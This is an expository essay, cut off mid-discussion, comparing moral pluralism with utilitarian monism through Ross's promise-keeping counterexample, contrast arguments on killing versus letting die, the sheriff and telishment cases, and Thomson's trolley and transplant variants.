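# Moral pluralism versus a single master principle: the counterexamples to utilitarianism and how they generalise

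## What a master principle is and what pluralism denies

Moral monism is the view that morality has one basic principle, a master principle, from which every moral verdict follows given the facts of the case. Moral pluralism is the view that there are several basic moral principles, none of which derives from another or from anything more basic. The best-known monist theory is utilitarianism, whose one principle is to produce the most good. Its critics usually describe cases in which the act that does the most good seems wrong, and many of them conclude that morality needs more than one principle.

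Suppose you have agreed to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you come upon an accident with several victims. You know first aid and could keep them alive until the paramedics arrive, but then your friend would wait for you in vain. This version of the example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). The original is in Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930), which gave pluralism its standard modern statement.

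Nearly everyone thinks you should stop and help. A utilitarian's reason is that giving first aid does far more good than meeting your friend for coffee. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, agreed that you should help but rejected this explanation. On his view, you have a duty to keep your promise and a duty to relieve distress, and in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty". The promise still counts, which is why you would feel some compunction about missing the appointment and would owe it to your friend to make up for it somehow. So monists and pluralists can agree completely about what to do and still disagree about what makes it right.

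### One principle or several

Monism is a claim about what makes acts right, so a master principle has to do more than give the right verdicts. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter of his 1930 book that sets out his theory, Ross argued that even if a very long inquiry found that every right act also produces the most good, this would be interesting but not morally important. The acts might still be right because they keep promises or repay kindnesses, and not because of their good results.

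Monists can have as many everyday rules as they like, provided each rule follows from the one principle. Pluralists derive rules too. Ross, for example, doesn't treat the duty not to lie as basic. He thinks lying is normally wrong because it injures the person who hears it and because anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises to say what they think. In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996), David McNaughton tests this account on the card game Cheat, where the players have to lie. These lies harm nobody and the rules of the game cancel the usual promise, so on Ross's account there is no moral reason against them. More broadly, McNaughton argues that utilitarians and pluralists are both trying to explain many duties by a few, and disagree only about how few are enough.

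A single sentence can state more than one principle, as "Maximise well-being and never break a promise" does. A single word can also cover several values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that "well-being" may just be a name for a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, in which case a theory on which only well-being matters is monist in name only. The philosopher Ruth Chang has described the difficulty this creates for monists. The simpler their account of the good, the less likely it is to make sense of how complicated our choices seem to be, but if they complicate the account, they move closer to pluralism.

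### The parts of utilitarianism

Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative produces more total well-being. Sidgwick (1907), in *Methods of Ethics*, the most systematic of the classical utilitarians, gave essentially this definition with "happiness" in place of well-being, and counted the happiness of everyone the conduct affects. In symbols, let w₁(a), w₂(a) and so on be the well-being that each affected person would have if the agent did act a, and let W(a) be their sum:

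W(a) = w₁(a) + w₂(a) + … + wₙ(a)

Then a is right if and only if W(a) ≥ W(b) for every act b that the agent could do instead. This formula combines four separate claims.

- Only outcomes count. That an act is a lie, or repays a debt, matters only through what it brings about.
- Only well-being is good in itself. For Sidgwick well-being meant pleasure, in a wide sense that takes in any consciousness desirable for its own sake.
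- The amounts add up, and it makes no difference whose they are. One unit each for ten people is worth exactly as much as ten units for one person. Sidgwick let pains cancel equal amounts of pleasure, so that the total is a surplus.
- The agent must maximise. An act that does a great deal of good is still wrong if another would have done slightly more.

A critic can reject any one of these claims and keep the rest. G. E. Moore rejected the claim about well-being. He thought that many things are good in themselves, among them affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty, and that the right act is the one that produces the most good of all these kinds together. Philosophers call this view ideal utilitarianism. Its test for rightness replaces W(a) with G(a), the total good that a would produce, and is otherwise unchanged. Moore could make this substitution because he also held that all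 good things share one property, goodness, in different amounts. The amounts don't always add up simply, since a thing may contribute more value in some combinations than in others, but there is always a total to compare.

Moore was therefore a pluralist about goods and a monist about principles. Conversely, someone could hold that well-being is the only good and still think that promises bind us for a separate reason. A master principle also doesn't have to mention good outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kant as the example, on the reading that every duty derives from one overarching principle. In the dispute over utilitarianism, "moral pluralism" means pluralism about principles, and adding to the list of goods does not by itself establish it.

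The view that we should always produce the most pleasure rests on two premises, that we should always produce the most good and that pleasure is the only good. Ross attacked the first premise because both Moore's theory and the older hedonistic theory depend on it. Attacking only the second would have left Moore's theory standing.

### Criteria, procedures and doubt

A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method people should use when they decide. Sidgwick held that the end that supplies the criterion need not be "the end at which we consciously aim", and that if people bring about more happiness by acting from other motives, utilitarians should prefer those motives. The obvious utilitarian procedure, as he described it, is to compare all the foreseeable pleasures and pains of each option every time. Someone who did this before every appointment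 to decide whether to turn up would waste a lot of time, make mistakes in their own favour and lose their friends, and so would probably produce less happiness than someone who simply kept their word.

This weakens one of Ross's arguments. He observed that when a plain man keeps a promise he thinks "much more of the past than of the future", and has no view about whether the total consequences will be the best possible. That seems true, but Sidgwick could agree, because it describes a decision procedure, and a monist can recommend that people deliberate as though there were a dozen basic principles. To challenge the criterion, a pluralist needs a case in which it and our moral convictions disagree about which act is right. Ross went on to offer one about promises.

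Pluralism differs from relativism, the view that moral truth varies with societies or persons, though people sometimes confuse the two. Ross's pluralism is closer to the opposite of relativism, since he thought the basic principles were as self-evident to a mature mind as the axioms of arithmetic, and true in any possible universe that contained moral agents. Pluralism is also different from being unsure which theory is correct. Someone who gives utilitarianism a 60% chance and Kant's theory 40% may hedge between the two, but thinks at most one of them is true, whereas a pluralist thinks several principles are true at once. The pluralist's doubt is about particular acts. Ross held that we know promises count, but that whether to keep this one today is never more than a matter of probable opinion.

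### Ross's duties

Ross offered the following list of basic duties "without claiming completeness or finality for it", and then set about shortening it.

| Duty | What it rests on | After the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, explicit or implicit | Stays |
| Reparation | A wrong one has done | Stays |
| Gratitude | Services that others have done one | Stays |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness that does not match merit | Joins beneficence |
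| Beneficence | The existence of others whom one could make better off in virtue, intelligence or pleasure | Stays, in a wider form |
| Self-improvement | The possibility of improving one's own virtue or intelligence | Joins beneficence |
| Non-maleficence | The possibility of injuring others | Stays |

Ross began the reduction with the idea that if some things are good in themselves, we have a duty to bring about as much of them as we can. Virtue and knowledge are equally good in me and in you, so the duty to improve myself and the duty to improve others have the same ground. If I feel more responsible for my own character, that is because I have more control over it. Pleasure is harder to fit in, because we recognise a duty to please others but hardly any duty to please ourselves. Ross's explanation was that we pursue our own pleasure so eagerly that we never ask whether it is a duty, and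 that we associate duty with giving pleasures up. He called the question "a very difficult one", and his explanation looks ad hoc. Justice was easier, because he counted happiness in proportion to virtue as a fourth kind of good, alongside virtue, knowledge and pleasure, so bringing it about is another way of producing good.

One of the five remaining duties, the widened duty of beneficence, is Moore's entire theory. Ross thus kept the ideal utilitarian's principle but denied that it is the only one. Three of the other duties arise from a past promise, injury or favour between particular people. The last is the duty not to harm others. Ross thought it distinct from the duty to do them good, and more stringent, since we don't generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. David Phillips, a sympathetic reader of Ross whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses,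 would drop non-maleficence and keep the other four. His view would still be pluralist, as would any view with at least two basic duties.

Ross called these prima facie duties but apologised for the phrase, because it misleads in two ways. It suggests a special kind of duty, when he meant something that bears on what our duty is. It also suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas the promise to your friend is a real feature of the situation and still counts after you decide to break it. The more exact modern term is pro tanto duty, a consideration that always counts for or against an act but that others can outweigh. Ross compared it to a force in physics. Gravity pulls a body one way even when other forces send it elsewhere, and the body's actual movement depends on all of them. Similarly, an act tends to be wrong insofar as it breaks a promise and right insofar as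 it relieves distress, and whether it is right depends on its whole nature. But Ross thought there was no rule for weighing duties like the one physicists have for adding forces.

### What monists hope to gain

People want a master principle in large part because that rule is missing. Sidgwick thought the aim of ethics was to "systematise and free from error" the moral judgements that most people make. He observed that ordinary people hold several principles at once and mix their methods, while the philosopher looks for unity even at the risk of paradox. A single principle would explain why ordinary rules hold, settle conflicts between them, and give us something to check them against, so that we could reject rules based only on habit or prejudice.

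Sidgwick's argument about conflicts is the most developed of these. Suppose truth, beauty, freedom and virtue are worth having apart from any pleasure they bring. They compete with one another, and pursuing any of them can cause pain, so we have "a practical need" to decide which to pursue and how far. Our principles must let us compare these ends with each other, and also with happiness, unless we call happiness worthless. Sidgwick asked what besides happiness could serve as the common standard, and said he had found no systematic answer worth serious consideration. In support, he pointed out that common sense already seems to value things like knowledge roughly in proportion to the happiness they lead to. When people challenged a branch of science, as they had recently challenged vivisection, both sides argued in openly utilitarian terms.

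This is an argument by elimination, and it depends on the assumption that comparing two things requires a common standard, which many pluralists reject. According to *Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, Sidgwick thought that the philosopher assumes at most one ultimate reason for action, yet he ended with two rival accounts of what we have most reason to do, utilitarianism and rational egoism (the view that each person should pursue their own happiness), which he found equally plausible.

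Ross accepted systematising, and himself cut his list of duties from seven to five, but he put a theory's fit with the facts before its simplicity. He saw no reason to expect in advance that every act that is our duty is so for the same reason. He had an especially good reply to Moore, who had refused to reduce the many goods to one because he thought philosophy had no business seeking unity "at the expense of truth". It is hard to see why that should hold for goods but not for duties. Moore also had to weigh knowledge against pleasure without a rule, so his theory handles conflicts no better than a list of duties does. Neither point applies to Sidgwick, for whom pleasure is the only good. On guidance, Ross could say to the hedonist only that nobody can trace an act's endless effects on everyone's pleasure, so hedonism does not provide the readily usable test it promises. That is a fair objection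 to hedonism as a decision procedure, but not to hedonism as a criterion of right action.

The two disagreed less about correcting prejudice than it seems. Ross allowed that some of our strongest moral revulsions may be relics of old taboos. But he denied that we should give up a conviction merely because it conflicts with a theory. He would give one up only when it conflicted with other convictions that "stand better the test of reflection". Philosophers now call the convictions that survive such scrutiny considered judgements, and test a moral theory by comparing its implications for particular cases with these judgements. Ross thought such convictions play the part in ethics that sense-perceptions play in natural science. Any one of them may be an illusion, but a theory that conflicts with enough of them is doubtful.

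## How a counterexample to a moral principle works

A counterexample to a moral principle is a case where the principle implies one verdict and our considered judgement is the opposite. Anyone who wants to keep the principle has to either deny that it implies that verdict or give up the judgement. Ross's case about a promise is worth studying because he anticipated that utilitarians would deny the implication and answered them with a little algebra.

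### One unit of good

Suppose you could do exactly as much good by keeping a promise as by helping someone to whom you have promised nothing. Under act utilitarianism, both acts are right and you have no reason to prefer either, because they do equal good. Ross wrote that he "should not hesitate" to regard keeping the promise as his duty.

A utilitarian can accept this and add "when the totals are equal, keep your promises" with very little change to the theory. Strictly speaking, that is a second principle, but it would almost never apply because exact ties are so rare.

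Ross then changes the case so that keeping your promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing. The other consequences of the two acts are equal in value. Act utilitarianism now requires you to break the promise, and the tie-breaking rule doesn't apply because there is no tie. Ross thought that only "a much greater disparity" would justify breaking it. If we still think you should keep the promise despite the extra unit, then it is more than a tie-breaker and has some weight of its own against the good you could do by breaking it. The case doesn't show how much weight, and Ross gave no figure.

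Ross also tried two variations. In the first, you promised A a service worth 1,000 units but could instead do A a different one worth 1,001. Ross thought the promise still holds, which would show that our objection is not simply to taking a benefit away from A. This version seems less clear than the original, since A might be delighted with the swap, and in real life you would just ask. In the second, there is no promise, but A is a very good man and B a very bad one. Ross denied that it is self-evidently right to give B 1,001 units rather than give A 1,000. Ideal utilitarians can answer this variation more easily than the original promise case. Ross himself counted happiness in proportion to virtue as a good, so they can count it too, and then 1,000 and 1,001 are not the true totals.

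### The reply about trust

Utilitarians can reply that the case never arises, because the other consequences never are equal. When you break a promise you disappoint A, but you also make A, and anyone else who hears about it, less confident that people keep their word. Commercial credit depends on that confidence, and without it we would each have to do everything for ourselves. Let x be the good that you do by keeping this promise and so strengthening general trust, and let y be the harm that you do to trust by breaking it. The real totals are then:

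Keep: 1,000 + x

Break: 1,001 − y

Unless x and y are tiny, keeping the promise wins. Ross's answer was to leave x and y alone and raise the benefit to B. Let it be 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is any amount above zero. After subtracting the damage to trust we get:

Break: (1,000 + x + y + z) − y = 1,000 + x + z

So breaking the promise scores z higher than keeping it, and z can be as small as we like. Here are the numbers for x = 20, y = 30 and z = 1.

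| | Keep the promise | Break it | Act with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benefits only | 1,000 | 1,001 | Breaking, by 1 |
| Trust included | 1,020 | 971 | Keeping, by 49 |
| Trust included, benefit to B raised to 1,051 | 1,020 | 1,021 | Breaking, by 1 |

In the last row, a utilitarian has already counted all the damage that a broken promise does to public confidence, and must still break the promise to gain a single unit. The trust reply therefore only raises the threshold for breaking a promise, here from 1,000 units to 1,050. Suppose, for illustration, that the promise also has a weight of its own equal to 200 units. Then we should break it only for a benefit above 1,250, and every benefit between 1,050 and 1,250 gives us a counterexample.

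The algebra assumes that x and y stay the same as the benefit to B goes up, but they may change. People readily forgive a promise broken for a very good cause, so y probably shrinks, in which case a smaller benefit to B is enough to make the totals equal. To avoid the counterexample, utilitarians would need the damage to trust to grow at least as fast as the benefit, however large the benefit became. Their theory would then never allow anyone to break a promise, not even to save the victims of a road accident.

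Even when we are told that the totals already include any loss of trust, our reactions may still reflect concern about it. Ross had a second case in which trust is not at stake. Two men are dying together, alone, and one could still keep a promise he made to the other. Nothing he does now will affect anyone's confidence in promises. Ross suspected that anyone who thinks he is free to ignore the promise has not reflected on what a promise is.

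As he tells it, this isn't quite a counterexample, because nothing else the dying man could do would produce more good. But suppose that keeping his word would give his companion 10 units of comfort, while breaking it would give himself 11. Act utilitarianism then requires him to break it, which seems plainly wrong. Utilitarians can reply that it seems wrong only because the habit of keeping promises is so useful in ordinary life, but then they accept what their theory implies and ask us to give up our judgement. They could also count a broken promise as bad in itself, but that changes the theory and raises new questions.

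The same method works against Ross, who held that we are bound to keep a promise only if keeping it brings about some good. Skelton's *Ross, William David (1877-1971)* recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Oliver Johnson. A man promises a dying friend that he will have the friend's body cremated, not buried, and believes that nothing of his friend will survive. Keeping the promise produces no virtue, knowledge, pleasure or justice, yet he seems bound to keep it. The damage a counterexample does depends on how much of the theory rests on the claim it refutes. Skelton suggests that Ross could drop his requirement and lose nothing, but a utilitarian can't drop the requirement to produce the most good, because it is the whole theory.

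### Varying one thing at a time

Ross's case depends on an implied comparison. Without the promise, nobody choosing between 1,000 units for A and 1,001 for B would feel bound to help A. Most people think they are bound once we add the promise and change nothing else. Since the promise is the only difference, it must be what changes the verdict. Philosophers call this a contrast argument, and it works like a controlled experiment.

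Philosophers also use contrast arguments to show that a factor makes no moral difference. The best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, is from James Rachels in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He argued that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, other features must explain the difference.

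It's surprisingly difficult to match a pair like this. Scott Hill points out that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. To give the killer the same choice, Hill imagines someone who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him instead of leaving him to drown. That seems worse than what either Smith or Jones did. Frances Kamm denies that the original two cases are morally equal. If killing the culprit would bring the child back to life, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn objects that Rachels asked how badly the two men behaved, which depends largely on their motives, whereas the claim about killing is that it takes more to justify than letting die. Two unjustified acts can be equally bad even when one would have been much harder to justify.

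Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, raised a more general problem. Even if Rachels's pair is perfectly matched and we agree about it, his conclusion depends on the premise that a feature that matters anywhere makes a difference in every matched pair. But someone else could produce an equally well-matched pair in which the killing seems far worse, and if both arguments were valid, killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kagan traced the premise to an assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each of its features. Those contributions might instead multiply, or combine in some other way. If they multiply, a feature that makes an enormous difference in one setting makes none where another feature has the value zero.

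Some everyday reasons seem to interact. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* repeats an example of John Horty's in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run. But a hot, rainy day is better for running than you would expect from either reason alone, because the rain cools you down.

### What the contrast still proves

If Kagan is right, Rachels's argument fails, but Ross's argument against utilitarianism does not. Rachels found no difference in one pair of cases and inferred that there is none in any pair. Act utilitarianism implies that, in every possible choice, a promise makes no further difference to what is right once the totals are fixed. Ross could therefore refute it with a single pair in which a promise does make a further difference.

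The algebra also holds up, because it adds only amounts of good, as utilitarians themselves do. The question is then whether the larger total settles what one should do, and we can ask this without assuming that the promise and the good combine by addition.

The promise case refutes the master principle more securely than it supports the list of duties that Ross wanted to put in its place. Ross held that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, and no number of cases in which promises count could prove that. A promise that a robber extracts at gunpoint may count for nothing. *Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model*, a paper on Kagan's argument, separates the assumption that contributions add up from the assumption that no feature can change the weight of another, or turn it from a reason for an act into a reason against. Ross never said that duties add up by a rule, but he does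 need at least part of the second assumption, because a pro tanto duty is supposed to count the same way wherever it appears.

Recent work suggests that simply adding up the morally relevant features of an act has problems even when those features don't seem to interact. Keeling considers a model that scores each feature +1 if present and −1 if absent, then multiplies each score by a weight. The act is permissible if the sum is high enough.

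- A witness should say that she saw the defendant plotting only if saying so would be both honest and just. Neither is enough alone.
- You promised your grandmother that you would give to the homeless if you could afford it, and you pass someone who needs money. The promise is enough reason to give, and so is kindness.

If both features have a weight of 1 and only one is present, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. If zero counts as high enough, the model gets the grandmother case right and the witness case wrong. If the sum has to be above zero, it's the other way round. Unequal weights don't help, because then one of the two features would decide the result alone. Keeling argues that four ways of repairing the model all fail.

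Defenders of addition usually answer such examples by saying that only our most basic reasons add up. In another of Keeling's cases, a bomb goes off if exactly one of two switches is thrown, one in London and the other in Chicago. One villain reaching a switch is a reason to panic, but a villain reaching each switch is not, because the basic reason to panic is the explosion, and throwing both switches doesn't cause one. A utilitarian could likewise say that promises matter only when they affect something else. To show that a promise matters in itself, we therefore have to hold fixed any more basic reason that might explain the difference it makes, which is why Ross took such care over x and y.

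Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends addition but not the way Rachels uses it. He discusses the value of outcomes, and his example is Kant's view that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. We might score the four possibilities like this.

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row, so it can't have one fixed value to add to the value of virtue. Brown replies that "virtuous" and "happy" are the wrong things to add. Their contents overlap, since each includes "virtuous or happy", and simple addition counts the overlap twice. Simple addition would also make "happy and happy" worth twice as much as "happy", which is possible only if happiness is worth nothing.

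If we divide the situations into parts that don't overlap, we can always find values for the parts that add up correctly. In this example the parts are denials, such as "not both virtuous and happy". Brown's method gives the four denials values of −2, 0, 2 and 4, in the order of the situations they rule out, from best to worst. In the best situation the last three denials are true, and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The values still add up, but we can no longer infer from this whether happiness makes the same difference to everyone, which was the step Kagan objected to.

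### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

In the middle row of the promise table, where trust is included and only 1,001 units are at stake for B, a utilitarian keeps the promise, as most of us think they should. Ross would still object that the theory gives the right verdict for the wrong reason, as he thought it also did about the road accident. On the utilitarian account, letting A down is wrong mostly because of the effect on public confidence, whereas we think that you would be wronging A.

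This kind of objection is harder to press. Ross tried to support it by pointing out that we are certain that a promise gives us a duty, but not certain that keeping promises tends to produce the most good. He thought that something we are unsure of could not be the ground of something we are sure of. But we can be certain of a fact without knowing what grounds it. People were certain that the stuff in their wells was water long before they knew it was H₂O, and it was water because it was H₂O. A utilitarian can likewise say that an act is right because it produces the most good, even if we are certain that it is right and unsure that it produces the most good.

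If a theory gives the wrong reason for a correct verdict, we should, where possible, look for a case where it also gives a wrong verdict. We can try taking the reason away and seeing whether the original verdict still seems correct. Ross does this with the two dying men. The utilitarian said that promises bind because of trust, so Ross took away trust, and the promise still seemed to bind. If no such case can even be imagined, the two sides agree about every act, and we have to compare their explanations directly.

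### Artificial cases

Many people dislike this way of arguing. Nobody has ever known that one act would do 1,001 units of good and another 1,000, and some other cases in moral philosophy are much stranger. Crain, in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (2023), complains that such examples concentrate on high-stakes decisions that most people never face, and describe the person deciding so thinly that readers fill in the details themselves. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in their reply, *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, also attribute to him the complaint that real decisions involve uncertainty, habit and past experience, and seldom come as a list of options.

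All of this is true of the cases, but Stoner and Swartwood answer that philosophers use them to test beliefs, and a test doesn't have to resemble ordinary life. A drug trial can be a good test even though it looks nothing like a consultation with a doctor. Extreme cases can even be clearer than normal ones. In the Monty Hall problem, there is a prize behind one of three doors. You choose a door, the host opens another that he knows is empty, and you may switch to the remaining one. Most people think switching makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones, it is obvious that you should switch, and then you can see that the same is true with three.

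Utilitarians are in an especially weak position to object to Ross's numbers. They believe we should do whatever produces the highest total good, so they must accept that such totals exist, and Ross assumed no more than that. He thought that good comes in definite amounts that we cannot measure with confidence.

A better objection is that we can't really imagine knowing the totals. In real life, a difference of one part in a thousand would be far smaller than any error in our estimates, so it would be sensible to ignore it and keep the promise. Perhaps our reaction to the case reflects that good sense. The comparison without the promise seems to answer this objection. The difference there is just as small and uncertain, yet we don't feel bound to help A. Doubt about the figures would make us indifferent between A and B, so it doesn't explain why we side with A only when we have promised.

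Cases can go wrong. Stoner and Swartwood mention stipulations that readers can't imagine and judgements that depend on the story's wording. Furman, in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?*, warns that stripping out distracting details may remove relevant ones too. Ross doesn't mention whether you could telephone A and ask to be let off, though most people would try that first.

Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, sorts these problems using a distinction from social science. An experiment has internal validity if its result comes from the thing the experimenter varied, and external validity if the result holds outside the laboratory. He imagines a study in which changing a candidate's hair colour in a photograph slightly changes how many people would vote for them. The finding might be internally valid and still not hold in a real election, where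 voters know much more about the candidates.

A counterexample needs only internal validity to refute a master principle. The principle is supposed to hold in every case, so a strange case counts as much as a familiar one, provided we can understand it and our judgement about it is sound. External validity matters when we want to apply a lesson from the case elsewhere. Stoner and Swartwood's example is the prisoner who knows where a bomb is about to go off. If we think torturing him would be permissible, we don't believe that torture is wrong in every conceivable case. But they say it would be a gross abuse of the example to conclude that real governments should have torture available.

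## Justice: punishing the innocent, sacrificing one for many, and unequal shares

People who call utilitarianism unjust may be making any of three complaints. The first, about desert, is that how we treat people should fit what they have done. The second, about rights, is that we may not do certain things to a person even when doing them would produce more good. The third, about distribution, is that it matters who gets how much well-being, as well as how much there is in total. Many of the famous examples raise two of these complaints at once, so it is easy to misjudge which part of utilitarianism they count against.

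### The sheriff and the innocent man

The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a small-town sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Act utilitarianism seems to require the sheriff to do so. McCloskey concluded in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (1965) that the theory "dictates unjust punishments". He agreed that the general good matters when we choose penalties, but thought we must first ask which punishments are just.

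The obvious utilitarian reply is that if the truth came out, people would lose trust in the law and stop respecting it, which could be worse than a riot. Ofei (1979), in *Punishment*, follows this exchange through several rounds. The critic says the damage happens only if people find out. The utilitarian says the sheriff would have to deceive other officials too, since any who heard about it would feel free to do the same. The critic then supposes that only one man knows and can be very sure of keeping the secret. As with Ross's promise, the utilitarian reply shows that framing people is nearly always a bad idea on utilitarian grounds, but the critic needs only one exception.

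In *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, Sprigge (1965) objected that the cases are often fanciful and so lose much of their force. That's a weak defence of a principle that is supposed to hold in every possible case. Sprigge's better point was that a theory that never clashed with ordinary moral opinion could not criticise it. Utilitarians should therefore expect some clashes, but this doesn't settle whether ordinary opinion is mistaken about the sheriff.

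J. J. C. Smart accepted that a consistent utilitarian has to say the sheriff ought to frame the man. McCloskey had written that Smart alone among contemporary utilitarians was "happy" to accept this, and Smart protested at the word in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). He was not happy about it, and he hoped that nobody would ever be in that position. He added that we would rightly fear a sheriff who could bring himself to frame the man, because someone that tough might do terrible things when tempted by self-interest. Utilitarians could therefore prefer to live among people too squeamish to do what utilitarianism requires in such a case.

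Smart also pointed out that if we refuse, hundreds of people die painfully. He doubted that anyone could balance those deaths against a serious injustice, as Ross's theory requires. This is a difficulty for Ross, but being unable to say how much an injustice weighs doesn't show that it weighs nothing. Act utilitarianism implies that an injustice has no weight beyond its effects on well-being.

Some defenders of utilitarianism think critics invented the problem. *Utilitarianism and the Punishment of the Innocent* (1997) traces the charge to the British Idealists, philosophers influenced by Hegel, and argues that it misrepresents the theory of punishment held by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. It also cites William Paley, an eighteenth-century utilitarian who wanted courts to worry less about convicting innocent people by accident. But Paley denied that anyone should ever knowingly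 sacrifice an innocent person's life, and wrote that "no end of punishment can ever require that". This history is useful, but Paley's beliefs don't settle what the principle of producing the most good implies.

### Telishment

John Rawls, who later became utilitarianism's most influential critic, defended it on this point early in his career. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. A judge looks back to the crime and jails J because he robbed a bank, while a legislator looks forward to the law's effects and supports jailing people because it protects everyone else.

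Rawls applied this to E. F. Carritt's older version of the sheriff case. In it, a very cruel crime has become common, the police can't catch anyone, and "we" could deter it by hanging an innocent man whom everyone believes guilty. Rawls asked who "we" are, since somebody must have the authority to do this. He described the institution that would grant that authority and called it telishment. Under telishment, senior judges may arrange the conviction of an innocent person when they think it would benefit society, but only during a wave of similar crimes and after consulting the head of the police, the justice minister and some legislators.

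It's hard to believe that this institution would do more good than harm. Nobody could check whether the officials were keeping to their limits, because the system depends on deceiving the public. People wouldn't know whether a convicted man was a criminal or a victim, and they would wonder whether they might be next. The institution would also weaken deterrence. Rawls compared punishment to a system of prices, which gives people a reason to avoid certain acts because they know the penalties in advance. Penalties that also fall on people who have done nothing are like prices that change at random.

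This is a good argument against telishment, but McCloskey's sheriff, who isn't proposing an institution, could accept it and still frame one man, once, in secret. Act utilitarianism assesses that act by its own results, so Rawls's defence works only for a different theory, one that uses the utilitarian principle to choose practices and requires officials to follow their rules. Even for that theory, Rawls said only that a utilitarian justification of telishment was "most unlikely". *Utilitarianism and Punishment* (1991), a later article by Smart, reports McCloskey's rejoinder that a practice of secretly punishing the innocent could conceivably have the best results.

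Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, argues that the problem moves to the legislature. Suppose vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless parliament makes blasphemy a crime punishable by a fine, and the police can't stop them. A legislator who looks only at consequences must vote for the unjust law, and every judge who then fines a blasphemer is following the rules. The case has the same structure as hanging an innocent man to appease a mob, since the state harms people who have done nothing wrong because a mob threatens something worse. It seems less shocking, though, and some people might accept the law as a sensible compromise.

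### Desert without a sacrifice

The sheriff case doesn't isolate desert. The man has done nothing to deserve hanging, but the sheriff is also killing him to save other people, and we might object to that even if there were no pretence of punishment.

Ofei describes a case that comes closer. Psychiatrists discover that the best way to reduce crime is to give criminals fifty acres, a tractor and three years of government support. A man who has committed a vicious assault enters the scheme and ends up with a large estate. His victim, who lost his job because of his injuries, sells pencils on a street corner. The attacker buys pencils from him and pays ten pence extra for each to soothe his conscience.

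The state hasn't sacrificed anyone here, and the scheme prevents future assaults. The objection must be that the attacker's good fortune is a response to his crime, because inequality alone doesn't explain our discomfort. If the victim had received the farm and the attacker were selling the pencils, the gap would be just as wide, but few people would mind. This counterexample is less decisive than the sheriff case, because one could reasonably support the scheme and also demand a farm for the victim.

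Desert also limits how much we may punish the guilty. Ofei quotes K. G. Armstrong's remark that whipping someone to death for a parking offence would certainly deter Armstrong from parking there. Bentham could answer that a penalty must not cause more suffering than it prevents. But he also thought penalties should be harsher where offenders are hard to catch, so a minor offence that is hard to detect could carry a heavier sentence than a serious one that is easy to detect.

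In *Punishment*, Bennett avoids imaginary cases and asks us to think of a real criminal whose punishment we support, and whether the fact that he committed the crime is directly relevant to our support. Most of us say yes. For a utilitarian it is relevant only indirectly, because punishing people who have committed crimes tends to have good effects. Ross made the same complaint in *The Ethics of Punishment*, where he wrote that just punishment is a "perfectly distinctive type of act" because the guilty person deserves it. Both object that utilitarianism reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, and in the sheriff case the same reasoning leads to the wrong verdict.

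### Transplant and the trolley

Philosophers usually use Transplant as a case about rights that doesn't involve punishment. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) made one version famous. In it, a brilliant surgeon has five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs. He sympathises but refuses. If she takes them anyway, he dies and the five patients live.

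Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not take a healthy man's organs to save five patients. The objection is that the man's body is his, and the patients' need doesn't entitle the surgeon to take it. Desert doesn't explain the verdict, because the five patients don't deserve to die any more than the healthy man does.

But most people think we may sometimes kill one person to save five. Philippa Foot, another British philosopher, had imagined the driver of a runaway trolley, or tram, which is heading for five workmen. The brakes have failed, but he can steer onto a side track where there is only one workman, who can't get out of the way. Everyone Thomson asked thought the driver may turn. In both cases one person dies and five survive, so the numbers can't explain why people judge the cases differently.

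Foot's explanation was that killing is worse than letting die. The surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die, whereas the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, and it's better to kill one than five. Thomson answered with a case in which the driver has fainted and you are standing beside a switch that would send the trolley onto the side track. You can either let five people die or throw the switch and kill one. She thought you may throw it. If she is right, killing one can't always be worse than letting five die.

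She also changed the surgeon's past. Suppose the surgeon made the five ill by carelessly giving them the wrong drug, so that if they die, she will have killed them. She must then choose between having killed five people and killing one, but she still may not cut up the young man.

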